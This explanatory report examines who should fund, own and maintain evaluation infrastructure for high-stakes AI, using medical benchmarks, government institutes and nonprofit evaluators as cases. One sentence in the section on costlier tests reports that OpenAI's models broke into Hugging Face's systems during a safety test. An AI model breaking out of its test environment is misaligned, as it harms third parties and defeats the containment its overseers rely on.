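# Who should fund, own and maintain evaluation infrastructure for high-stakes AI

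## What evaluation infrastructure is and who provides it now

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and how they fail. Evaluation infrastructure is everything that outlasts a single test: the questions, the data behind them, the software, the computers, the staff, and the agreements that let testers access a model. A developer is the company or group that builds an AI system. An evaluator is the person or body that tests the system and reports the result, and is sometimes also the developer. Governments, universities, charities, hospitals and AI companies all supply some of this infrastructure now, but there is no settled rule about who should supply what.

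### From a question to a published score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. JHealthBench-L, released in November 2026, is a small benchmark that tests how well chatbots answer patients' health questions in Japan. It is a useful example because its makers published most of their costs.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) builds on HealthBench, a set of health conversations released by OpenAI. Physicians wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, with positive points for good advice and negative points for errors. One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about acute chest pain, and one of its criteria gives 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance on the Brazilian numbers. The researchers gave this conversation to 18 models three times each. None of the 54 answers earned those points when the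 criteria were simply translated into Japanese, but 48 of the same answers did when the criterion used Japan's ambulance number, 119.

Corrections of this kind need experts. A language model drafted a Japanese version of every criterion, with citations. A specialist physician then accepted, rewrote or deleted each one, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The process took about 80 physician-hours and cost roughly 860,000 yen for 80 conversations, one of which the group later dropped.

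Grading the answers for the main comparison required more than 110,000 separate verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, far too many for physicians, so the group used a second language model. To check the model's grading, the group had physicians mark 997 criteria by hand and settled their disagreements. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.851 against the settled verdicts, while pairs of physicians scored 0.756 against each other. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because it was scored against verdicts in which the physicians' disagreements had already been settled.

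Computing was cheap. It took about 50 hours on a single graphics processor in the lab, plus $60 for the use of commercial models. Access was also nearly free, because anyone can pay to use a released model. These costs exclude the researchers' time, which may well have been the largest expense. A model's score on a conversation is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn, and its published score is the average over all 79 conversations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 0.627.

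The rights to HealthBench's data cost nothing, since OpenAI's licence lets anyone copy and alter it and no real patient appears in it. Data from real cases is harder to use. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a medical safety benchmark from consultations at Stanford's hospitals, and physicians first had to rework each case by hand so that nobody could trace it to a patient.

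Evaluation infrastructure includes security, which outsiders tend to forget. Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which raises the model's score without raising its ability. To prevent it, Hisada and colleagues compressed their test files and put marker strings in every record. These strings help to trace leaks and let developers filter the test out of training data, but developers must choose to do the filtering. A held-out set, meaning questions and answers that the evaluator keeps from developers, gives stronger protection. Wu and colleagues published part of their benchmark, held out the rest, and made two models memorise the public part. Both models got nearly everything right on the public questions but not on the private ones, so a gap between the two scores can be used to detect contamination.

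Benchmarks also need repairs. Reviewers of the Japanese version flagged 67 items, and about a third of the faults came from the original HealthBench. One criterion took 8 points off an answer for sound instructions on what to do while waiting for an ambulance. Another reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." Finding such faults is getting cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of an automatic audit of a 500-task benchmark at $200 to $400. Fixing them is harder, at least in medicine. In the Japanese project, the drafting model flagged criteria that contradicted themselves, but only the physicians noticed ones that were clinically redundant or too demanding.

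Even a benchmark without errors becomes outdated as medical guidelines change. The Japanese criteria already reflect a 2025 guideline on blood pressure and a 2026 vaccination policy. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the best systems score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Wu and colleagues note that language models have already saturated the older tests of medical knowledge.

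### Why other tests cost more

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are much more expensive to test. They need a test bed, a real or simulated environment in which to try them out. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) imitates a hospital's record system, using altered, de-identified Stanford patient records. An agent has to look up results, order tests or drugs and write notes. A panel of 11 physicians checked the 100 tasks. The researchers gave all 12 models the same test setup, meaning the software, instructions and tools around the model, which can affect its score.

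The setup can also change the cost of an evaluation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes one comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the setup. The same article reports that 21,730 agent runs for one public leaderboard cost about $40,000, and that a single run of one benchmark on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) cost $2,829. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, but the cost of running benchmarks has held steady or risen because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

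Questions hard enough to test frontier models are also expensive to produce. *EternalMath* (2026) reports that Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, needed nearly 1,000 experts and a $500,000 prize pool. Besides keeping the questions from leaking, evaluators have to contain the system they are testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test in July 2026.

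### Five powers

Providing a test can mean paying for it, owning the questions, choosing the evaluator, running the test, or deciding what the public gets to read. People often argue as if the same body always did all five.

In the Japanese case, these powers were split between organisations. A government research programme paid for the work. The Nara Institute of Science and Technology, a university, and Ubie, a health-technology company, adapted questions originally produced by OpenAI, ran the test and published the results. Nobody outside the project chose them as evaluators. OpenAI's own models were among those tested, but it held none of the other four powers, and its licence for the original questions gave it no say over how others used them. Its best model finished third, behind two of Anthropic's.

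In the reverse arrangement, a developer could hire an outside evaluator, let it write and keep its own secret questions, and reserve the right to cut parts of the report. The evaluator would then control the test's content but not what is reported. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the field's known hazards, the conflict of interest that evaluators may face when they take money from the developers they judge or sell them other services. Whether this conflict changes findings is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on which powers the developer holds besides funding.

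### When a test is high-stakes

A test becomes high-stakes when somebody acts on the score. A developer may use it to decide whether to release a model, a hospital to decide whether to buy a clinical tool, and a company to show that it has met a legal duty. All of these uses already exist in some form. The leading developers have tied release decisions to capability thresholds, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols, as Dave and colleagues point out. American health systems typically have to justify the cost-effectiveness of a commercial radiology tool before they use it, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

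The makers of a benchmark do not control which of these purposes it is used for. Hisada and colleagues warn that scores on 79 conversations must not be used to justify letting a chatbot practise on its own, but their licence would not stop a hospital from using them that way.

### Medicine and frontier AI

Medicine has many small AI products and little data to test them on. Stanford HAI found that by December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 AI devices from more than 600 companies, most of which had only one or two. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology. Training sets for medical imaging are roughly a hundredth the size of those for ordinary images, and the data is scattered across hospitals. Developers in different specialties test on different datasets, so direct comparison is hard.

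Medicine has regulators, but they have not yet ensured that AI is rigorously tested. Most manufacturers bring AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a route that requires no new clinical trial. Of the devices that had clinical studies, only 2.4% had data from a randomised trial. The same survey cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and 5% used real clinical data.

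In frontier AI, by contrast, a handful of companies build the leading models, and each can decide who examines its models before release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days for this work instead of weeks. The models also change faster than the tests. The sample answers that the Japanese physicians marked came from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. By the time the group ran its main comparison in October 2026, it was testing newer models from all three developers.

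In medicine the scarce resource is patient records, which hospitals hold, while in frontier AI it is early access to the model, which the developer holds. An arrangement that works well for one may therefore do little for the other. But the two fields increasingly overlap. Wu and colleagues cite a figure that 66% of American physicians already use language models, many of which are general-purpose.

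### Who provides it now

Five kinds of provider, existing or proposed, recur in the debate. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, and METR is a nonprofit that does the same. MedHELM is a collection of medical tests led from Stanford, and MedPerf is a platform for testing models on data that stays inside hospitals. MLE-bench is OpenAI's test of machine-learning engineering, and AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A pooled fee is a charge on developers that goes into a common fund, from which a neutral body pays evaluators. Medical device makers pay similar fees towards FDA review, but the FDA does the reviewing itself.

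| Kind of provider | Medical example | Frontier example |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Japan's SIP research programme (paid for JHealthBench-L) | UK AI Security Institute |
| University or charity-funded institute | MedHELM | METR |
| AI company | HealthBench | MLE-bench |
| Consortium | MedPerf | AILuminate |
| Neutral body with a pooled fee | FDA user fees (nearest relative) | Proposals only |

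### The Oxford memo

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper from January 2025, was an early attempt to say which provider should do what. It sorts the development of evaluations into four approaches. Government AI safety institutes can do the work alone, which gives them independence and access to classified information but is expensive. They can also work with contractors, who add expertise but have to be coordinated. Outside groups can develop tests on grants, with more room to experiment but less public control over quality. Finally, AI companies can develop the tests themselves, cheaply and expertly, but with an obvious conflict of interest.

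The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing which body should develop a test, but the memo lists eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the relevant expertise is, whether the work needs security clearance, how urgent it is, and how strongly the body wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, how much it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily an outsider could verify that the finished test works. The decision has two steps. The first is to identify the bodies capable of developing the test. The second is to choose among them by considering which would be fastest, which are independent enough for the stakes and, where a body's interests differ from the public's, whether a government would notice if its test did not work.

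In the first of three worked examples, the procedure assigns government to test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the test needs classified knowledge and deep access to the model. In the second, it assigns several grant-funded groups to study whether a model helps people towards such weapons with unclassified information, possibly with a duty on companies to develop tests that others can verify. The third example, on cyberattacks, gets the same answer as the second. This suggests that secrecy and access mostly determine who should run an evaluation, and that the criteria help less in choosing between an outside group and a company when neither is an obstacle.

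The memo also combines powers that are better kept apart. Its grant-funded approach includes money from both governments and AI companies, even though Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on companies may go easy on them. They propose that a public body negotiate access on the evaluators' behalf. They also worry that a government institute could lose its budget and become a "single point of failure", yet none of the criteria covers who will repair a test in its third year or who holds the patient records, which may be the first thing to settle for a medical test.

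## The case for government funding and government test centres

The Oxford memo assigns governments the tests that depend on state secrets. The economic argument for public funding is broader and applies to tests of medical chatbots as much as to tests for bioweapons risk. Reliable tests help far more people than will ever pay for them, so the market alone will produce too few.

### The public-good argument

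Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can withhold it from people who don't pay. Published test results fit this description. If a sound test shows that a chatbot misses one heart attack in ten, hospitals, insurers, regulators, patients and rival developers can all act on the finding, though hardly any of them will have paid the physicians who wrote the questions.

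Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into a simple model. A benchmark has a validity, B, which measures how well its scores separate better systems from worse ones. Investment, I, raises validity at a cost C(I), and validity produces a benefit to society, V(B). A planner who counted every benefit would keep investing until the last pound spent brought in one more pound of benefit:

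V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer collects only a share of the benefit, α, which is less than 1. It therefore stops at the point where

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

and that point comes sooner. Suppose a new set of questions costs £1 million to write and is worth £3 million to everyone who would rely on it. A producer that can collect a fifth of this value would get £600,000, so it doesn't write the questions.

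Tests also become less informative over time through contamination and saturation. In the model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, so someone has to keep writing harder questions as systems improve. Esposito and Zhang assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer experts can write the questions. Maintaining a test is then a permanent and growing expense, and the producer still recovers only a fraction of it.

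Esposito and Zhang's evidence is much narrower than their conclusion. It comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, and covers more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This supports the assumption that hard questions are expensive, but it doesn't show that the market supplies too few of them, since markets supply plenty of things that need scarce experts. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that pay data cannot measure what a hard question is worth to society, and the size of α is still an open question. Micro1 also has a stake in the matter, because it makes its money from this labour.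 The model-drafted criteria in the Japanese project suggest that the cost of expertise may be falling.

Esposito and Zhang's proposal to keep live questions secret is also in some tension with the argument for public funding. Whoever holds secret questions can charge developers to take the test, as examination boards charge candidates, which leaves only the published score as a public good. This weakens the case for subsidising tests that developers are eager to take, but the case remains strong for tests they would rather avoid, such as those for dangerous capabilities.

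Even where the argument holds, it only settles who should pay. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes benchmarks, proposes a federal hub in *Benchmarks Matter*, its submission to the White House. The hub would maintain a portfolio of tests and report on them regularly, but the government would work with existing outside organisations, presumably including the foundation, instead of building everything itself. Esposito and Zhang go further and propose publicly funded institutes that would write and maintain tests, modelled on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, or its British counterpart, the National Physical Laboratory. These institutes would recruit and pay top professionals to write questions. The law would protect the institutes from the companies whose systems they test, but Esposito and Zhang say much less about protecting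 them from ministers.

### What only a state can do

The second argument for government is that a state has powers no charity or company can acquire. It can vet staff and show them classified material, and it can pass a law that requires a developer to hand over a model. Grants to outside groups would be enough to solve a lack of money, but they would not give those groups these powers.

Laws of this kind need officials who understand the technology. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), drew a comparison with the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. On this view, a government that buys all its testing from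 outsiders will struggle to judge what they tell it.

So far, governments' power to compel access to AI models is mostly hypothetical. Neither of the two best-known government evaluators of frontier AI has a legal right to examine a model.

### The British and American institutes

The UK government founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and inform ministers about them. The institute tests leading models before and after release. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, along with priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has attracted strong researchers despite paying less than the private sector. This matters for the public-good argument because a state test centre must compete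 with other employers for scarce experts.

The AI Security Institute gives away part of what it builds. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. The institute also publishes research. In one comparison, it found that leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In December 2026 the institute published results from its hardest mock company network.

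All of the institute's early access to models depends on developers' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a statutory power over access among ten gaps in British AI policy. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a disagreement with a company about safety will lead to any action.

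The warning followed an interruption in the institute's access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Access returned after 17 days, following lobbying by Narayan. A British statute might not have prevented this, because most of the developers concerned are American or Chinese, and the committee accepts that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by launching elsewhere first.

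The American counterpart, part of NIST, is smaller and much less stable. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its job is to assess the safety of new models that companies share voluntarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The center has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.

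One CAISI director lasted only days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

Congress may give the center a more secure legal basis. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write it into law, under a fourth name, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this sum insufficient. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knows how much the center needs. The public-good argument doesn't settle the amount, because it implies only that a government should spend more than the market would.

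The US government has other leverage. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts. But the ability to block a model doesn't give the government a right to examine it, or a good test to use.

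### Public test centres in medicine

What medical test centres need most is patient records, and public funders already have long-standing relations with the hospitals that hold them.

The largest example is TEF-Health, a European Union project for testing AI and robotics in healthcare. EBRAINS's *TEF-Health* lists the project's funding as 60 million euros for January 2023 to December 2027, shared among 51 partners. That averages roughly 235,000 euros per partner per year. The partners include large hospitals such as the Charité in Berlin, medical universities, certification authorities and national measurement institutes, so the project already resembles what Esposito and Zhang propose.

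TEF-Health serves developers whose prototypes work in realistic conditions but are not yet finished systems. They can try a product in a real or simulated clinical setting, use a virtual testing service, and get help with evaluations that make it easier to bring the product to market. The project also offers business development. This combination is convenient for developers, but it makes TEF-Health partly a promoter of the products it tests and gives its staff some reason to want clients to succeed.

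The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has designed a programme that separates testing tools from building them more sharply. In June 2026 its Common Fund, which pays for projects that cut across the agency, invited applications to run a single Validation Center, which would test tools that help doctors make decisions by combining medical images with other patient data. NIH's *Validation Center for Precision Medicine with AI* sets aside about $2.7 million for fiscal year 2027, and the award can last up to five years. Other calls in the same programme fund the teams that build the tools.

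The centre must continuously collect and label test data, and keep it apart from the data that the funded teams use for training. It must apply standard protocols to every tool, and its findings will go on a public website. It also has to build software that lets hospitals check a model's accuracy in their own clinics and notice when performance drifts. Ideally, this software will outlast the programme. This work should make the tools easier to compare than most medical AI products.

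The separation between testers and builders has limits. The same fund pays both, and it has an interest in showing that its programme worked. The centre must also make up to ten small awards a year, some for developing software, so it could end up judging tools it helped to pay for. Publication takes place "in consultation with the model developers". The centre's coverage is also narrow, because it tests only tools from this one programme and leaves out the commercial devices that most hospitals buy.

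A second NIH project is less advanced. NIH (2026) and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a federal health research centre, tried out methods for checking AI on several of the agency's projects. They found that researchers lacked standard benchmarks and testing methods, and so kept building their own tools at considerable cost. One would expect such duplication when nobody supplies a public good. In March 2026 they recommended an AI Assurance Lab that would develop shared benchmarks, testing methods and guides. The lab would help researchers build better systems but would not examine the results as an outsider.

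### Is a government disinterested?

The usual reason for preferring a public evaluator is that it doesn't profit from the results of its evaluations. But governments buy AI, promote their national AI industries, and change with elections.

The British government does several of these things at once. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, without saying over how many years. The same package adds £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies and includes a new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI has also put £5.6 million into the institute's Alignment Project, which funds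 research on making AI behave as intended. None of this money pays for tests of OpenAI's models, but the government has something to lose if its relations with these companies worsen.

The institute may take on a commercial role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support Britain's AI testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They suggest it help set the standards domestic firms must meet to win government work. This would probably improve the supply of evaluators, but it would also give the institute a reason to favour standards that suit British firms.

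The American evidence is more troubling. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect this now that the center no longer publishes.

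The secrecy extends beyond the center. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that lets the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A test whose results and rules are both secret may help officials, but hospitals and foreign governments learn nothing from it, so it loses most of the value that justified public funding.

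The government's role as a customer creates another conflict. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Although the dispute was over terms of use and involved no safety test, a developer in conflict with one part of a government may reasonably doubt that another part will evaluate it fairly. Developers on good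 terms with the government may hope for leniency.

### How far insulation can go

Defenders of public evaluation can point out that governments have handled such conflicts before. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) cites crash tests and aircraft certification as cases where nobody relies on the manufacturer's word alone. A legislature could give an AI evaluator similar standing, for example by setting a fixed term for its head and a legal duty to publish by a set date. The House bill would make the American center harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve its funding.

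The federation doubts that this would be enough in the United States. It expects two Supreme Court decisions to significantly erode agencies' neutral technical oversight. *Loper Bright* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The federation therefore wants private auditors to do the testing under federal supervision. Britain has no equivalent obstacle, and Parliament could protect the institute whenever it chose. The institute is now part of the government, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

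Elected politicians can still have a role if the testing institute is independent. The Commons committee argues that ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. An independent institute could measure what a model can do and publish the results, and ministers would then have to defend their response.

A second safeguard is to have several national institutes, so that no single government controls the findings. Ten other countries have set up bodies similar to Britain's. This has already helped, since the British institute has kept publishing results about American models while its American counterpart has published none. But the 17-day interruption showed that the safeguard is fragile, because Washington can cut off every other institute at once as long as most leading developers are American.

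Published methods help too. Esposito and Zhang distinguish between a test's questions, which should stay secret while in use, and its procedures, which should be public. Outsiders can then learn who governs the test, how it recruits experts, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. Shared software such as Inspect makes it easier for another institute to repeat a test. People also notice when regular publication stops, as Congress did in August.

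Openness works least well for classified tests, which are also the tests the state has the strongest claim to run. When the questions, procedure and results are all secret, outsiders have to trust the government that ran the test. Letting a legislative committee or an allied institute with the right clearances inspect these tests would partly solve the problem.

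## The case for universities and charity-funded institutes

Universities and charities cannot force a developer to hand over a model, and they rarely see classified material. Their defenders reply that most tests require neither compulsory access nor classified material, and that the evaluator's freedom to publish bad results matters more. A university that finds that a chatbot misses heart attacks can publish the result without losing sales or embarrassing a minister.

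### Reputation and open methods

An academic group that tests chatbots earns little when the chatbots do well. Its standing depends on what other researchers think of its work, so hiding or exaggerating a result is risky, while a well-supported finding that a chatbot performs badly makes a good paper. But reputation only keeps evaluators honest if somebody can catch their mistakes, so the case for academic testing relies heavily on openness. If a group publishes its code, its instructions to the model and as many of its questions as it can, a sceptic can rerun the test.

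Without outside evaluators, AI companies "grade their own homework", in the words of Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). The brief found that no major developer offered these evaluators comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged their research. It called for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Without one, even researchers free of commercial pressure may worry about losing their accounts or being sued.

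METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published results both favourable and unfavourable to companies that sell AI coding tools. METR's *Why donate?* credits its supporters for work that includes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Companies that sell these tools had little reason to pay for that trial. METR also published a finding that favours them, that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

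### MedHELM

MedHELM is the medical branch of HELM, a Stanford project that runs many language models through the same large set of tests. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models scored about 99% on exam-style medical questions, but doctors and hospital staff spend much of their time on other work, such as writing notes, answering messages and arranging referrals.

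The group therefore began with a list of tasks. One clinician helped organize the tasks from an earlier review into a list of 98, grouped into 5 categories and 21 subcategories. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties took a half-hour survey in which they assigned each subcategory to a category and rated the list's completeness. They chose the intended category 96.7% of the time and gave an average completeness rating of 4.21 out of 5. The sorting exercise was rather easy, since most people would guess that scheduling belongs under "administration and workflow". The clinicians' 107 written comments were probably more valuable. After reading them, the group expanded the list to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

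Next, the group looked for data to fit each subcategory. It used 19 existing benchmarks, made 5 more from medical datasets that nobody had yet used to test language models, and built 13 new ones where nothing suitable existed. Of the 13 new benchmarks, 12 use health records. Stanford's hospital system supplied data on routine office work such as sorting referrals. Other partners contributed mental health counselling data from India and care plans from Nigeria. The 37 benchmarks cover every subcategory, but 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark each, so a model's score in those areas is weak evidence of its ability.

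Anyone can download 16 of the benchmarks, and another 7 require approval. The remaining 14 are private, both to protect patients and to prevent contamination. Researchers can submit a model to the Stanford team, which runs it on the private benchmarks on its own secure computers and posts the result on a public leaderboard. Outsiders can therefore repeat up to 23 of the tests but have to trust Stanford for the other 14, though Stanford has much less at stake in the results than a developer would. Bedi and colleagues suggest that artificial records might one day replace the private data.

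Software can grade most of the benchmarks by comparing the model's answer with a correct one. For the 13 that ask for free text, three language models each rate the answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check this jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers from two of the benchmarks. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. Bedi and colleagues present this as a success, and replacing some of the jurors barely changed the results. However, an older automatic method that only measures an answer's similarity to a reference text reached 0.44. With 56 answers, differences this small don't mean much, and the check mostly shows how often doctors disagree about what a good answer looks like.

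MedHELM compared nine models from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini tied for first, each winning 66% of head-to-head comparisons, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 23%. All nine did worst on administration, where scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.63, and much better on writing notes and communicating with patients. Office work may therefore not be the safe place for a hospital to start. The more useful finding for buyers is that general rankings were a poor guide to performance on medical tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked at the 86th percentile on general benchmarks but the 44th on MedHELM.

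Running the whole suite cost between $805 and $1,850 per model at May 2025 prices, which a university can easily afford. Labour was the larger expense, and Stanford supplied most of it, along with much of the new data. Most of the paper's more than 80 authors work for Stanford University or its hospital system. Eight authors list Microsoft as an employer or affiliation, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, which made three of the nine models. This link shows that a university project isn't always independent of the industry, although the three models' rankings of joint first, fifth and seventh don't look like favouritism.

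Keeping MedHELM current is harder than building it was. The newest model in the published comparison dates from February 2025, and the paper appeared in January 2026, so the ranking was already old when most readers saw it. The leaderboard is meant to solve this by letting anyone propose a new model or dataset. But only Stanford can run the private tests, and publishing a paper doesn't oblige it to keep doing so. A hospital choosing a chatbot today should check which models the leaderboard covers before relying on it.

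### METR and its money

METR studies the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI agents. Unlike a university department, it has no students, hospital or endowment to support it, so its rules about money matter more.

METR is funded mostly by charity, with some public money. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its public funders are also its partners.

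METR has, however, accepted model access and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for use of their models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Using free tokens for evaluations is easy to defend, because a developer that wants its model tested might reasonably cover the running costs. Tokens for METR's own engineering are closer to a gift, since METR would otherwise have to buy them or do without. They are also more valuable than they were a few years ago, because AI agents now do so much programming. A company that disliked a report could end this support without breaking any promise about funding.

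In its conflict-of-interest policy for staff, METR commits to removing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the policy's test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Staff write down every potential conflict and what the people concerned did on the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would trust the assessment materially less. The question is sensible, but the people answering it work for METR. Bak-Coleman doubts that the wider field would pass the test, and notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was in talks with the company about a job.

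Other evaluators have made different choices. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, thinks developers should pay. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks for market rates but rules out payment that depends on the result. The nonprofit Epoch AI relies mainly on grants but also does paid work for developers, including the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners and tries to charge them at least as much as industry consultants would, to avoid subsidising them. It also keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

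*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by the AI auditing institute AVERI, proposes audits of every frontier developer that also cover its security and internal governance. It describes the present field as a few specialised private evaluators, including METR, and a few government agencies. Only some developers take part, all of them voluntarily, and the work mostly concerns what models can do. Donations can pay for a handful of careful assessments a year, but it is hard to see them paying for such broad audits of every frontier developer.

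### Do companies act on the findings?

An evaluator's independence is worth less if developers ignore its results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, is the most systematic attempt so far to find out whether they do.

The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Many findings were neutral or reassuring, or described no particular company's model, so the team kept only the 211 that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

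The team looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. The team found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%). Governments did little better, with some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one case.

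The 86% probably overstates how often companies ignored a warning. A developer that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the people who found it, is counted as not responding. Outsiders can't tell how many quiet fixes there were, which is a reason to want companies to report them. Companies also had only a few months to react to the latest reports. The figure also pools findings from governments, universities and nonprofits, so it can't show whether developers take one kind of evaluator more seriously than another.

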